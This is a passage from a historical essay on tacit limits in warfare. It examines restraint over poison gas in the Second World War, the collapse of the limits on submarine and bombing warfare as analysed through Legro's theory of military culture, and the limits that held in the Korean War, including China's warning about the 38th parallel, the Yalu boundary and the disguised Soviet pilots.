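The claim that nobody used gas holds only for combat in Europe, and even there Soviet accounts dispute it. They describe German troops forcing poison gas into the Adzhimushkay quarries near Kerch, in eastern Crimea, where soldiers and civilians were sheltering after the Germans took the city in May 1942. Others attribute the deaths there to smoke or fumes from explosives. According to the Evening Post's *Use of Poison Gas in Europe* (1942), Roosevelt was asked in early June about gas in the European theatre and said that reports existed but were not yet authoritative. The article does not say where the reports came from. If the Soviet accounts are right, Germany crossed Churchill's line within weeks of his broadcast, and Britain did not respond.

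Italy had used gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although it had ratified the Protocol. Army documents discussed by the historian Wakabayashi show that Japan began using gas in China immediately after full-scale war broke out in July 1937. In November 1941 an American intelligence brief concluded that Japanese units had used gas in experiments, in training, and when their troops were in extreme danger, and predicted that they would use it in future wherever it seemed necessary or advantageous.

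Roosevelt (1942), in *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*, threatened Japan with "retaliation in kind and in full measure" if it kept using gas in China. The United States never carried out the threat. Overy explains that the Allies wanted solid knowledge that an enemy was using gas as an approved tactic, and they had no firm proof of that in China. Japan later stopped making gas and training for gas warfare. Brown attributes this largely to Japanese reliance on Roosevelt's promise not to use gas first, so the promise may have influenced Japan more than the threat did.

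The German state murdered people with gas for much of the war, using carbon monoxide and the pesticide Zyklon B in extermination camps. These killings did not breach the limit between the armies, because the prisoners were not a belligerent, but they rule out any explanation that depends on Hitler's government finding gas too cruel to use. Lewis says that the Nazis gassed the Jews because their victims could not hit back. The victims' inability to retaliate cannot explain why the Nazis murdered them, but it helps explain why the same government did not use gas against the Allied armies, which could retaliate.

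Ethiopia and China could not retaliate with gas either. This pattern is the best evidence that restraint in Europe was mutual, and that a state might observe a limit with one enemy while ignoring it with another. But a state's inability to retaliate did not always lead to a gas attack. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald list later wars, including Korea and the French war in Algeria, in which a state with gas did not use it against an enemy that could not respond in kind.

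### Fear of reprisal

Lewis attributes the restraint on both sides entirely to mutual deterrence and thinks the Protocol had virtually no effect. The documents from July 1944 support him well. Churchill thought only fear of retaliation held Germany back, and his military advisers made no moral argument when they rejected his proposal. Fear of reprisal also explains the restraint on the Eastern Front better than respect for law does, since Germany fought there with very little regard for the laws of war. The Allies were able to carry out the threat. Overy writes that by 1943–44 the Royal Air Force had expanded its stock of gas bombs and listed German cities to attack if Germany used gas first.

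Fear of retaliation explains less about why gas was not used at the beginning of the war. SIPRI notes that the countries Germany overran in its early campaigns apparently lacked the means to use gas in defence, and that the Germans had no inclination to use it against them. Britain and France might have retaliated on their behalf, but neither had yet promised to. The German army was winning quickly with tanks and aircraft and had little need of gas.

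Bombing is a greater difficulty for the view that fear of retaliation prevented the use of gas. Each side bombed the other's cities even though the other could retaliate in kind. Overy calls this a paradox, because anyone who holds that view has to explain why the same fear did not protect cities from explosives and fire.

The war in the Pacific offers a further test. American forces suffered heavy losses against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, and the Chemical Warfare Service considered gas the most promising weapon against them. It also estimated that bombing Japan with gas could cause five or ten million casualties. A gas attack on Japan might have led to retaliation in Europe, but that danger ended when Germany surrendered in May 1945. In June, General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, raised the question of using gas, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not settle it in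 time to make a recommendation to President Truman before the Potsdam Conference. The successful atomic bomb test then overtook the discussion.

Price and Tannenwald treat the Pacific case as restraint without any threat of retaliation in kind. Brown allows that the possibility of Japanese retaliation against China and American forces had some effect, so the threat was weak rather than absent. The period also lasted only about three months, during which American leaders moved closer to using gas. The case shows that fear of reprisal was not the only obstacle to using gas, but not how long the other obstacles would have lasted without it.

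### Low military value and unreadiness

In *Chemical Warfare: A Study in Restraints* (1968), Brown looked for those other obstacles inside the armed forces and concluded that military leaders had so little interest in gas that the question of starting a gas war rarely reached the politicians. Officers remembered that gas had added to the supply load in the First World War without replacing any other weapon. Soldiers had to eat, sleep and give orders in protective gear, and decontaminating a single mile of road was an enormous job. Gas was plainly effective if only one side used it, but Brown thought it did not seem worth the trouble once the enemy replied in kind.

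In the repeated game, the low value of gas makes mutual restraint more attractive relative to mutual use, and it reduces the temptation to attack first if the enemy is sure to reply. Low value and fear of reprisal are therefore partly the same explanation. Brown's more distinctive claim is that a lack of readiness made first use difficult. The United States produced gas in bulk but shipped only masks and other protective equipment in large quantities. It kept enough gas overseas for significant retaliation, but not enough to begin a full-scale gas war. A commander who might have wanted to strike first would have had to wait for supplies, and by the time they arrived the occasion would probably have passed.

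This explanation accounts for the American delay in 1945 better than fear does. It also fits the early German victories and the advice that Churchill received. But it doesn't fit the moments when leaders themselves raised the question of using gas. Churchill did so without prompting from his generals, and the RAF had plans and bombs ready. Germany had large stocks, including a nerve agent that its enemies did not have. Specialists also did not agree that gas was of little use. The American committee that advised the Allied command tended to see it as decisive if used in large enough quantities, while its British counterpart saw it as a supplement to explosives and incendiaries.

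Meselson found Brown's main point almost self-evident, since an army is unlikely to use a weapon it has neither accepted nor prepared. It is harder to explain why armies had not prepared. Brown reports that American policy had assumed for decades that the United States would use gas only in retaliation, and that Roosevelt, like the presidents before him, wanted a complete ban. The Chemical Warfare Service's official history plays down the president's influence and suggests that military leaders would have objected if they had seriously doubted his policy. In either case, logistics alone did not cause the shortage of gas at the front.

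### A moral and legal taboo

Richard Price, a political scientist, thinks a taboo was largely responsible for the unreadiness. He and Nina Tannenwald accept that leaders feared reprisals, but ask why leaders feared gas so much more than firebombing or submarine attacks on merchant ships. They answer that diplomats, campaigners and the public had already marked gas as a separate and illegitimate kind of weapon. Without that history, they argue, armies might well have made gas an ordinary weapon.

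Price and Tannenwald stress that the history could easily have gone another way. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 accepted the ban on gas shells partly because no such shells existed and the promise seemed unimportant. In the 1920s the American and British chemical industries exaggerated the power of gas to win protective tariffs, and the armies' gas departments did the same to avoid abolition. The public fear they created revived the campaign for a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts recommended treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding its use only against cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a total ban instead. That treaty never came into force, but its wording became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

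This history adds the first step missing from Schelling's argument about "no gas" by explaining how total abstention became an option when the experts had preferred a partial rule.

The taboo also helps explain the contrast between gas and bombing, and Roosevelt's evident disgust at gas. It explains much less about the leaders who came closest to using gas in combat. Churchill dismissed the moral objection and believed that nearly everyone recovered from gas. Hitler's government was murdering people with it. Price and Tannenwald argue that states treated gas as unacceptable between "civilised" nations but less so elsewhere, and note that Italy justified its attacks by calling Ethiopia uncivilised. By that logic, gas should have been likely on the Eastern Front, because Nazi leaders regarded the Soviet peoples as inferior and treated them accordingly. A better explanation for why it was not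 used there is that the Soviet armies could retaliate and had an ally that had promised to join in.

The three explanations therefore apply at different stages. The taboo set gas apart from other weapons and slowed preparations for it, and the lack of preparation left commanders with few attractive chances to use it. When leaders in London and Berlin considered using it anyway in 1944, the arguments they received were mostly about military disadvantages and retaliation. *Cooperation under Fire* (Legro, 1995) gives more weight to the armed forces' organisational cultures, an explanation that depends on comparing gas with bombing and submarine warfare.

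### How much of the restraint was tacit

In September 1939, as the war began, Britain, France and Germany exchanged assurances that came close to a wartime agreement to keep a peacetime rule. This makes it harder to call their restraint tacit. Schelling's phrase "largely tacit" is defensible mainly because all three governments treated the assurances as insufficient and kept preparing for the others to break the rule.

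Later communication was mostly one-way. Churchill and Roosevelt announced what they would do and asked Germany for nothing in return, but their promises held only as long as Germany also refrained from using gas. The United States had no treaty obligation, so its limit on gas rested on Roosevelt's declarations. The limit was therefore public, but each side's confidence that the other would keep to it came from watching events month by month.

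The belligerents also left much of the limit's scope unstated. Britain and the United States did not treat the gas chambers as a reason for reprisal, and they did not retaliate for Japan's use of gas in China, though Roosevelt had threatened to. The belligerents had not agreed on how much proof a reprisal required or how to handle an accident. After Bari, the Allies could have told Germany that the gas came from a damaged ship and that they still intended to use gas only in retaliation. They kept the incident secret instead, apparently because they doubted Germany would believe them.

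## Why limits on bombing and submarine warfare failed in the same war

Britain and Germany entered the war in September 1939 with limits on three kinds of warfare. Each had said it would not be the first to use gas, would not bomb civilians or undefended towns, and would not sink merchant ships without providing for the people on board. About a year later, only the limit on gas was left. Legro (1994) points out in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* that the stakes of the war were the same in all three cases, so they cannot explain the different outcomes.

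### Submarines

The limit on submarines was the most detailed. Under the London Protocol of 1936, which both countries had accepted, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew in a place of safety, which did not normally include lifeboats on the open sea. The rules made an exception for ships that persistently refused to stop or that resisted a search. Obeying the rules was dangerous because a submarine had to surface, which exposed it to attack by aircraft and warships.

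Hitler wanted his submarine captains to follow the rules anyway. Unrestricted submarine attacks had helped bring the United States into the First World War, and he still hoped to avoid fighting either Britain or America. The submarines sailed with orders to comply, and Karl Dönitz, who commanded them, repeated the orders by radio on 3 September, the day Britain declared war.

That evening the submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* about 250 miles northwest of Ireland, and 112 people died. The submarine's captain, Lemp, said he had mistaken the ship for an auxiliary cruiser, a civilian vessel converted for war. Hitler and Admiral Raeder, the head of the navy, were convinced that no German submarine was responsible and learned the truth only when Lemp returned at the end of the month. The first breach was therefore an accident, or at least one that no government had ordered. Germany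 denied sinking the ship, and Dönitz had the entry in the submarine's log replaced.

Britain called the sinking deliberate and took defensive measures. It armed merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, and from October it encouraged them to ram submarines. Legro thinks some of these measures violated the spirit of the Protocol, if not its letter. German submariners used these measures to argue that they could no longer treat merchant ships as harmless.

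Germany then dropped the rules in stages. On 23 September Hitler allowed captains to sink ships that used their radios when ordered to stop. By early October they could ignore the rules in the North Sea and attack darkened ships off the British and French coasts without warning. From 17 October they could attack any enemy merchant ship except passenger liners, and from November they could attack most enemy liners too. The navy presented some of these steps as responses to British conduct, but they were policy rather than reprisals, because Germany was not offering to return to the limit.

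One German document shows how hard it can be to tell policy from accident. On 22 September a member of the naval staff suggested that the leadership give "silent approval" to attacks on darkened ships in areas where only British vessels sailed. Captains would have to write in their war diaries that they had mistaken each ship for a warship. Dönitz testified after the war that the navy never forwarded such an order. If captains had done this, even an honest German record would have listed deliberate breaches as mistakes.

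British submarines kept to the rules until the spring of 1940. On 12 December 1939 the submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* at 2,000 yards and could have torpedoed it while submerged. Instead the *Salmon* surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, but a German aircraft chased the submarine away. The *Salmon*'s captain reported that he had considered himself bound by international law.

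Britain had much less to lose than Germany by obeying the rule they shared, though. The British surface fleet had already cleared much of Germany's merchant shipping from the seas. This left British submarines with few targets, so Britain gave up little by restraining them and could not deter Germany by threatening to retaliate in kind. Germany had no comparable surface fleet, and submarines were its best means of attacking the trade on which Britain depended.

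### Bombing

No treaty covered bombing. On 1 September 1939, as Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked the governments involved to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities as long as their opponents did the same. Britain, France and Germany accepted without negotiating with one another, so they had not settled what made a city unfortified or how close to a factory a bomb had to fall to be allowed.

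German aircraft also bombed Warsaw heavily that month. On 14 May 1940, during the invasion of the Netherlands, they destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed more than 800 people while Dutch and German officers were discussing the city's surrender. Germany deliberately used bombing to force a surrender, but its control of the attack also failed, because a recall signal reached only some of the bombers. Historians still disagree about whether Warsaw and Rotterdam were defended cities, which armies could lawfully bomb, or victims of terror raids.

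British bombers had hit Mönchengladbach, in western Germany, three nights before Germany bombed Rotterdam. Legro calls this the first strategic raid of the war and says it may have been an accident. The historian H. W. Koch has speculated that Bomber Command acted on its own authority, since the War Cabinet was still debating such raids from day to day. On 15 May the Cabinet approved a bombing offensive against Germany, with oil plants and railways as the declared targets. Rotterdam made the decision easier to defend, but the Cabinet had been considering it since before that attack.

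Germany did not retaliate, though reports by the SS security service show that its leadership knew about the raids. According to one of his generals, Hitler assumed that somebody had panicked under the pressure of the battle in France, or that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had acted alone. That may have been true of the first raid, but not of those after 15 May.

The best-known breach came on the night of 24 August 1940. Twelve German bombers overshot their targets, an aircraft factory and oil refineries about twenty miles east of London, and hit the city, which Hitler had forbidden them to bomb. Four people died. Hitler had the crews sent to the infantry. The next day Churchill called for retaliation, and about a hundred bombers set out for Berlin.

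Britain presented the Berlin raid as a reprisal, but Churchill had been interested in bombing Berlin since July, when he asked for plans by 1 September. Legro suspects that Churchill knew the London bombing was a mistake and wanted an excuse to bomb Berlin. The London bombing involved twelve aircraft and killed four people, so it hardly looked like the start of a campaign. The claim that Britain had intercepted Hitler's order sparing London is weaker, since it rests on a single uncorroborated interview.

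More British raids on Berlin followed. On 4 September Hitler promised in a speech to wipe out British cities in return, and on 7 September the Luftwaffe, the German air force, began the mass attacks on London known as the Blitz. The attacks were partly a reprisal, but German commanders also hoped to draw the RAF's remaining fighters into battle and break British resistance. The bombing of British cities continued until May 1941 and killed more than 40,000 civilians.

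The political scientist George Quester's *Deterrence Before Hiroshima* (1966) treats the early air war as an attempt at deterrence and bargaining. According to Legro, Quester argues that Churchill may have bombed Berlin to provoke Hitler into retaliating against London. German attacks were wearing down Fighter Command, which Britain needed to prevent an invasion, and retaliation against London would draw the bombers away from its airfields.

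If Quester is right, the bargaining failed because Britain no longer wanted the limit. In repeated-game terms, Churchill preferred mutual bombing of capitals to mutual restraint, at least for those few weeks, so the threat of a reprisal against London attracted him instead of deterring him. The threat of retaliation cannot sustain a tacit limit when one side would gain from being retaliated against. But the evidence for this motive is sparse. Frederick Sallagar, in his 1969 history of the escalation, objected that on 24 August Fighter Command was not yet in the terrible condition it would reach two weeks later. The theory also looks more convincing in hindsight, because the attacks did shift to London and the RAF did recover.

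### What the armed forces wanted

Legro argues that the difference comes from the culture of each country's military services, meaning their shared beliefs about the right way to fight a war. A service promotes officers who hold these beliefs and directs money, training and planning to weapons that suit its preferred way of fighting. When war comes, political leaders depend on the services for advice and can choose only among the operations the services have prepared. Military culture therefore shapes what the state wants, including whether it wants to keep a limit.

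The same beliefs affect how a government interprets an accident. Armed forces that favour the weapon involved tend to call the accident deliberate and press for retaliation, while those that dislike the weapon tend to accept that it was an accident and keep it quiet.

The German submarine service revived its First World War doctrine of attacking trade and taught captains to be aggressive and not to miss opportunities. It had trained them so little in identifying types of ship that it had to send out instructions on the eve of war. The Royal Navy, by contrast, believed in battleships and regarded submarines as a weapon for weaker powers. In its first submarine accident, a British submarine sank another, the *Oxley*. Legro thinks this fits the kind of target British crews had trained to attack.

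The roles were reversed in the air, where the RAF built its plans around attacking the enemy's homeland. Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF for most of the 1920s, held that bombing's effect on morale outweighed its material effect by 20 to 1. The Luftwaffe mostly planned to destroy enemy air forces and support the army. It required even its heavy bombers to be able to dive, which made them worse at long-range bombing. Neither country's armed forces had much enthusiasm for gas.

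In the 1994 article, Legro tests this theory against three other explanations of how accidents lead to escalation. The first is friction, the Prussian theorist Clausewitz's term for the confusion and bad luck of war. The second is the standard view of military organisations, that they all seek freedom of action and use whatever they have practised using. The third is the security dilemma, in which each side fears the other will strike first. The table gives the prediction he derives from each.

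| Case | Friction | Standard view of militaries | Security dilemma | Culture | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German submarines | Escalation | Escalation | Restraint | Escalation | Escalation |
| British submarines | Escalation | Escalation | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint |
| German response to RAF raids | Escalation | Escalation | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint |
| British response to London bombing | Escalation | Escalation | Restraint | Escalation | Escalation |
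| German gas | Escalation | Escalation | Escalation | Restraint | Restraint |
| British gas | Escalation | Escalation | Escalation | Restraint | Restraint |

By this count, each of the three rival explanations is right in two of the six cases, and culture is right in all six. The rivals are wrong mainly because they predict that Britain and Germany would behave alike, and the two countries behaved differently in four of the cases.

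In his 1995 book, Legro considers two broader explanations, the balance of power and the influence of international rules, and finds both weaker than culture. If the balance of power explained restraint, a state would break a limit when doing so would improve its military position. This fits German submarine warfare fairly well, since Britain was an island that lived by trade. But the timing is odd, because Germany had only 26 ocean-going submarines, about a third of which could be on station at once, and Dönitz thought he needed 300. The explanation fits bombing less well. On 7 May 1940 Churchill opposed unrestricted bombing because Germany was stronger in the air, yet eight days later Britain started it, despite being the weaker side. Germany also never used nerve gas, although it was the only state that had any.

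The strength of the rules does not explain the outcomes any better. Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, judges a rule by how specific it is, how long it has lasted and how widely states accept it. The submarine rules were at least as specific as the ban on gas, and the major powers had reaffirmed them only three years before the war. If strong rules produced restraint, the limit on submarines should have been among the last to fail, but Germany had largely abandoned it within two months of the war's start. The limit on bombing lasted longer, although its rules were the weakest.

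### Doubts about the theory

The theory's fit with all six cases deserves some suspicion, especially since Legro both identified each culture and judged each outcome. He infers a service's culture from its doctrine, plans, exercises and correspondence. These preparations also make a weapon easy to use, so the theory comes close to predicting that armed forces will use what they have prepared to use.

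Legro also has to decide which culture was dominant within a service. The German navy had a strong battleship tradition alongside its submarine tradition. The historian Williamson Murray argues that the Luftwaffe emphasized strategic bombing, while Legro considers that emphasis a minority view within the service. If Murray is right, German restraint in the summer of 1940 needs another explanation. Hitler wanted peace with Britain so that he could turn east, and Legro concedes that this explains part of the restraint.

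The comparison between the German and British responses is also uneven. Germany did not retaliate for raids on industrial towns in the west, while Britain retaliated for bombs on its capital. When British bombers attacked Berlin, Germany retaliated against London, even though its air force supposedly did not favor such a campaign. In responding to attacks on their capitals, the two countries behaved much more alike than the table suggests. The table also leaves out Warsaw and Rotterdam, which Legro mentions only in a footnote.

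Some of the evidence about accidents is also open to question. Legro argues that Lemp should have recognised the *Athenia* because the evening was clear and the ship was neither zigzagging nor sailing without lights. In other accounts, the liner was blacked out. If it was, ordinary confusion would be a much better explanation, and there would be less need to explain the sinking by training.

The six cases are not independent tests, because they involve two countries in one war and the same few leaders made most of the decisions. They were chosen for a good reason, since a fight for survival is where one would least expect a service's customs to outweigh military need. But the war in the Pacific fits Legro's explanation badly. He groups the American navy with the British as one that had neglected the submarine between the wars. Yet within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December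 1941, the American navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. The United States had accepted the same rules as Britain and Germany, and the order was policy from the start. The navy's culture of indifference to submarines did not delay it, probably because Japan depended on shipping and American submarines were among the few forces that could reach those ships.

The theory is therefore more convincing as an explanation of how the military services filtered information and narrowed their leaders' choices than as a complete explanation of why limits fail.

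### How the limit on gas differed

The limit on gas was easier to recognise than the other two, as Schelling's argument about "no gas" would suggest. The submarine rules were precise on paper, but a captain had to apply them while looking through a periscope, and the enemy could change a ship's status by arming it or having it report by radio. The limit on bombing depended on distinguishing a factory from the houses around it. Crews flying at night in 1940 often missed by miles, so people on the ground could not tell whether the crews had aimed at a refinery or the town.

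A weapon's usefulness compared with the alternatives mattered more than its usefulness in itself, because a state finds it much harder to give up its only means of winning than one of several. Planners on both sides expected gas to be effective, but explosives and incendiaries could serve many of the same purposes. Germany had no good substitute for submarines in attacking British trade. After France fell in June 1940, Britain had no army on the Continent, and Churchill wrote on 8 July that he did not "see a way through" without an overwhelming bomber attack on Germany.

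For both submarine warfare and bombing, only one side's military doctrine favored breaking the limit, but that was enough to end it. The German submarine service wanted to attack trade, while the Royal Navy had little interest in using submarines that way. The RAF wanted to bomb Germany, while the Luftwaffe had other priorities. Gas was the only one of the three weapons that the armed forces of both countries preferred to fight without.

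Both governments also made allowances over gas that they did not make for the *Athenia* or the bombs on London. When Polish defenders used mustard gas at a bridge near Jasło in September 1939, killing several Germans, the German command assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it. In December 1940, after reports that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia, the War Office in London decided that Britain should not publicise any such attack, because officials feared that protesting without retaliating would make Britain look afraid of a gas war.

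The warring states tolerated breaches of the limit on gas partly because they wanted it to last, so tolerance cannot fully explain why it did. Tolerance also did not save the limit on bombing. Germany ignored British raids for more than three months, but the raids after 15 May were deliberate, and ignoring them gave Britain no reason to stop.

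## How the Korean War stayed within its limits

In Korea, one obvious limit failed before the belligerents settled on another that lasted. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950 and drove the American and South Korean defenders into a corner of the peninsula around the port of Pusan. On 15 September General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations (UN) forces, landed troops at Inchon, far behind the front, and the invading army broke up. The UN forces could have stopped at the 38th parallel, the old boundary between the two Koreas, but they crossed it, and China entered the war. The lasting limit was the Yalu River, which separates North Korea from Manchuria in north-eastern China.

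### China's warning about the 38th parallel

On 1 October China's premier and foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, announced that China would not stand idle if imperialists invaded its neighbour, according to the China Mail's *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950). Beijing and Washington had no diplomatic relations, so late the next night he summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. In the Chinese text of the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou warns that if American troops cross the parallel, China will *guan*, a verb meaning roughly to take a matter in hand. He does not mention sending soldiers. Panikkar objects that the Americans might cross within twelve hours, while his government would need eighteen to act on his cable. Zhou replies that this is the Americans' business.

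The threat that reached Washington was more definite than the Chinese text. On 5 October Webb (1950), the acting Secretary of State, told American embassies in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* that China would send troops to defend North Korea if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. In the Chinese text, Zhou refers only to American troops but makes no explicit exception for South Koreans. That text comes from an official selection of his papers, so the editors may have cut something. Either way, the warning American officials received was clear, so vague wording can hardly excuse what they did next.

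President Truman had authorised the crossing on 27 September, so heeding Zhou would have meant reversing an order. *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) finds that officials grew more worried as the warnings accumulated but still did not expect China to intervene in force. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) dismissed the Indian reports as politically biased. The American ambassador in Moscow called Zhou's warning a ploy. Most officials also believed that Moscow directed Beijing, and since the Soviet Union was plainly keeping out of the war, they inferred that China would too. Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought he had reassured the Chinese about American aims and that it would be "sheer madness" for them to attack.

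A few people in the State Department disagreed. The Office of Chinese Affairs wrote that it wasn't safe to treat the threat as a bluff, and U. Alexis Johnson, who worked on north-east Asia, suggested sending only South Korean troops north. Their superiors kept to the plan. On 15 October MacArthur told Truman that China could get no more than 50,000 to 60,000 men across the Yalu, and that UN forces would slaughter them. Chinese troops began crossing within four days, and by late November about 300,000 were in Korea.

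China had hidden the evidence that would have made its threat believable. Slantchev, in *Feigning Weakness*, describes troops marching on mountain roads under orders to freeze whenever an aircraft appeared, with officers allowed to shoot anyone who moved. He explains the secrecy with a bargaining model in which one state makes a demand and the other accepts it or goes to war. If the second state fights, it can pay for extra forces, which are worth the cost only against a strong opponent. A strong state therefore wants to look strong while it bargains and weak once the fighting starts. In some equilibria, it makes the same modest demand as a weak state, giving up a better settlement for surprise.

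This fits China's position, since American aircraft could have destroyed its columns on the road. It is also a general problem for tacit limits, because a warring state may most want to hide the forces that would prove it could punish a breach.

Stopping at the parallel might not have kept China out of the war. On 29 September the American ambassador in Moscow passed on a report from Panikkar that Chinese leaders expected the Americans to carry the war into China and restore Chiang Kai-shek, whom the Communists had driven to Taiwan (Kirk 1950, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*). The historian Chen Jian, using Chinese sources that Schelling did not have, has argued that Mao leaned towards intervention well before the crossing. But the Chinese leaders debated the decision into mid-October, which suggests that the crossing influenced it. On the 13th, Mao reported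 that they had agreed to enter the war even without Soviet air support, and could begin by attacking South Korean units (Mao 1950, *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai*).

### How the Yalu became a limit

At first Washington tried to keep a buffer south of the Yalu. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, told MacArthur on 27 September to use only Korean ground troops near the Chinese and Soviet borders. On 24 October he ordered all his forces forward anyway, according to the Army history on Korean War Online. The Chiefs questioned the order but let it stand.

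Chinese troops attacked UN units in the following days. In early November MacArthur ordered his bombers to destroy the bridges over the Yalu. Three hours before take-off, the Joint Chiefs cabled him to postpone all bombing within five miles of the border, as Kim (2010) recounts in *US Policy on Korean War (2)*. MacArthur protested that men and supplies were pouring across the bridges, and demanded that Truman see his objection.

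The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1950) replied on 6 November with a compromise. MacArthur could bomb the Korean end of the bridges, but not dams or power plants on the river, and he had to take "extreme care" to keep out of Manchurian territory and airspace. The Chiefs agreed that destroying the bridges would help protect his troops, but they feared that China and even the Soviet Union might increase their effort if they saw an attack on Manchuria. They mentioned nothing that the enemy was holding back in return. At this stage the Yalu was a limit Washington had set for itself out of caution.

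The limit made the raids harder, because bombers had to hit only the southern half of a bridge without flying over the far bank. Anti-aircraft guns fired from both sides of the river, but Time reported that the Americans kept their bombs south of midstream. The raids had modest results. Many of the Chinese had already crossed, and according to a report in Papers Past, the Yalu usually froze hard enough in early December to carry military traffic.

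After a huge Chinese offensive in late November threw the UN forces back, American commanders argued openly about whether to keep the war inside Korea. At a meeting in Washington, Admiral Sherman and General Vandenberg, the heads of the Navy and the Air Force, favoured telling China to leave Korea or face attacks in Manchuria, according to a record at the Truman Library. The meeting reached no agreement on this. MacArthur complained of a "privileged sanctuary" behind the border, and in February 1951 he said he could not safely undertake major operations in North Korea without striking enemy bases there. Truman dismissed him on 11 April. Even MacArthur accepted some limit on the war. After his dismissal, he told the Senate that he wanted to bomb and blockade China, but Time reported that he thought an American ground invasion would be wrong.

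That same month, Truman approved an order allowing the UN commander to strike air bases in China if the enemy launched a major air attack on UN forces from outside Korea. General Omar Bradley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, later wrote that he kept the order from MacArthur because he feared MacArthur would act on it prematurely. MacArthur's successor, Matthew Ridgway, received it. Enforcing the limit through the threat of reprisal required both bombers and control over one's own commanders, since a commander eager to widen the war could have used a minor raid as an excuse to strike.

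### Schelling's list and what happened

Besides the restraint over China, nuclear weapons and bases in Japan, Schelling lists two more limits on the communist side in the extracts on Isegoria. The communists did not attack American ships at sea, except with shore batteries, and did not bomb anything in South Korea, not even the vital port of Pusan.

Schelling overstates the communist side's restraint. North Korean fighters attacked airfields around Seoul in the first days of the war. Later, after American aircraft had destroyed most of its air force, North Korea sent slow biplanes south at night. In June 1951 two of them bombed the airfield at Suwon, destroying one American jet and damaging several others. In June 1953 night raiders burned about five million gallons of fuel at Inchon.

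Schelling also left out naval mines. In October 1950, Soviet-supplied mines off Wonsan, on North Korea's east coast, sank two American minesweepers in one day and delayed a large landing by about a week. In all, mines sank five US Navy vessels during the war. North Korean aircraft also attacked a British destroyer, the *Comus*, in August 1950.

Despite these attacks, a weaker version of the list holds. The communist side never mounted a sustained air campaign against South Korea's ports, and it did not attack Japan. The Americans answered the night raids with searchlights, guns and night fighters, and did not treat them as a reason to bomb Manchuria. The order of April 1951 likewise required a *major* attack from *outside* Korea. The limit in practice therefore allowed small raids, which fits poorly with Schelling's view that only a difference in kind can serve as a limit. Geography probably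 helped, because the biplanes could fly from North Korea and their raids did not involve the border.

### Soviet pilots in disguise

The most serious secret breach was in the air, where Soviet fighter pilots fought American airmen over North Korea from November 1950 until the war ended. Between 40,000 and 70,000 Soviet personnel served in the air war, including anti-aircraft crews, according to John Schuessler's review in Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020). Soviet records credit them with shooting down 1,097 enemy aircraft, far more than American records of air combat losses support.

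Stalin tried to hide the Soviet pilots' involvement. The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that they could not fly over territory held by UN forces, where a crash would expose them. They flew aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings and were supposed to speak Korean on the radio. They carried small tablets with Korean phrases spelled out in Cyrillic letters, according to *The Russians in MiG Alley* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. But in combat they shouted in Russian, and their commanders gradually relaxed the rules.

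Washington soon discovered that Soviet pilots were fighting in Korea, despite their disguise. American linguists at a university in Seoul listened to Soviet air force frequencies, as one of them recalled in American Heritage. A National Intelligence Estimate, quoted by Korean War Educator, concluded that "a de facto air war exists" between the UN and the Soviet Union. The government kept this from the public. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, later explained that Americans would have demanded retaliation, "and we did not want war with the Soviets."

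The political scientist Austin Carson developed a theory of this silence in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and his book *Secret Wars* (2018). He argues that both governments kept quiet to avoid a much larger war. States often hide operations to gain an advantage over the enemy or to avoid opposition from their own voters, but neither motive explains why Washington would hide an enemy's intervention. If Truman had announced that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, he would have faced demands to attack their bases, and Stalin would have found it harder to back down in public. By saying nothing, both could keep fighting within the same area.

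Carson adds that when a government goes to such trouble to disguise its pilots, and the enemy discovers them anyway, the enemy can see that it does not want a wider war. In an E-International Relations interview titled *Austin Carson*, he described the two sides as tacitly cooperating to conceal events. He calls this collusion, though neither government had to propose it to the other.

Nitze's explanation supports Carson well. Washington may also have had a simpler motive for not publishing the evidence, because doing so would have revealed to the Soviets that Americans were listening to their radios. This is an inference about the Korean case, and it cannot explain everything, because American pilots were also hearing Russian voices and Washington could have cited their accounts.

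The reviewers question how widely the theory applies. Jessica Weeks points out that leaders want to stay in power, and that a democratic leader who intervenes covertly risks looking passive or, if the news leaks, seeming to have evaded democratic checks. Carson accepts that looking passive does hurt leaders, but he guesses that those who plunge their country into a very large war seldom survive politically. Dan Reiter notes that secrecy limits the size of an operation. China could not have driven American forces back with a covert intervention, so it sent a huge army openly and called the soldiers volunteers. By Carson's own count, his explanation fits 12 of the 16 interventions he studied across four wars.

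In 1966, Schelling doubted that general war would follow once American and Soviet troops shot at each other, though some people expected it. He was right, at least about airmen, since Soviet pilots had fought Americans in Korea without that happening. But both governments had taken care that nobody had to react to the fighting in public.

### Pursuit across the river and an attack on a Soviet airfield

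Soviet and Chinese fighters could take off in Manchuria, attack American aircraft over North Korea and return to safety. In November 1950 Washington considered "hot pursuit", which would have let American pilots follow them across the border, and raised the idea with its allies. Johnson (1950) recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that a French diplomat asked whether Washington was consulting France or only notifying it. The allies objected, and Washington dropped the idea.

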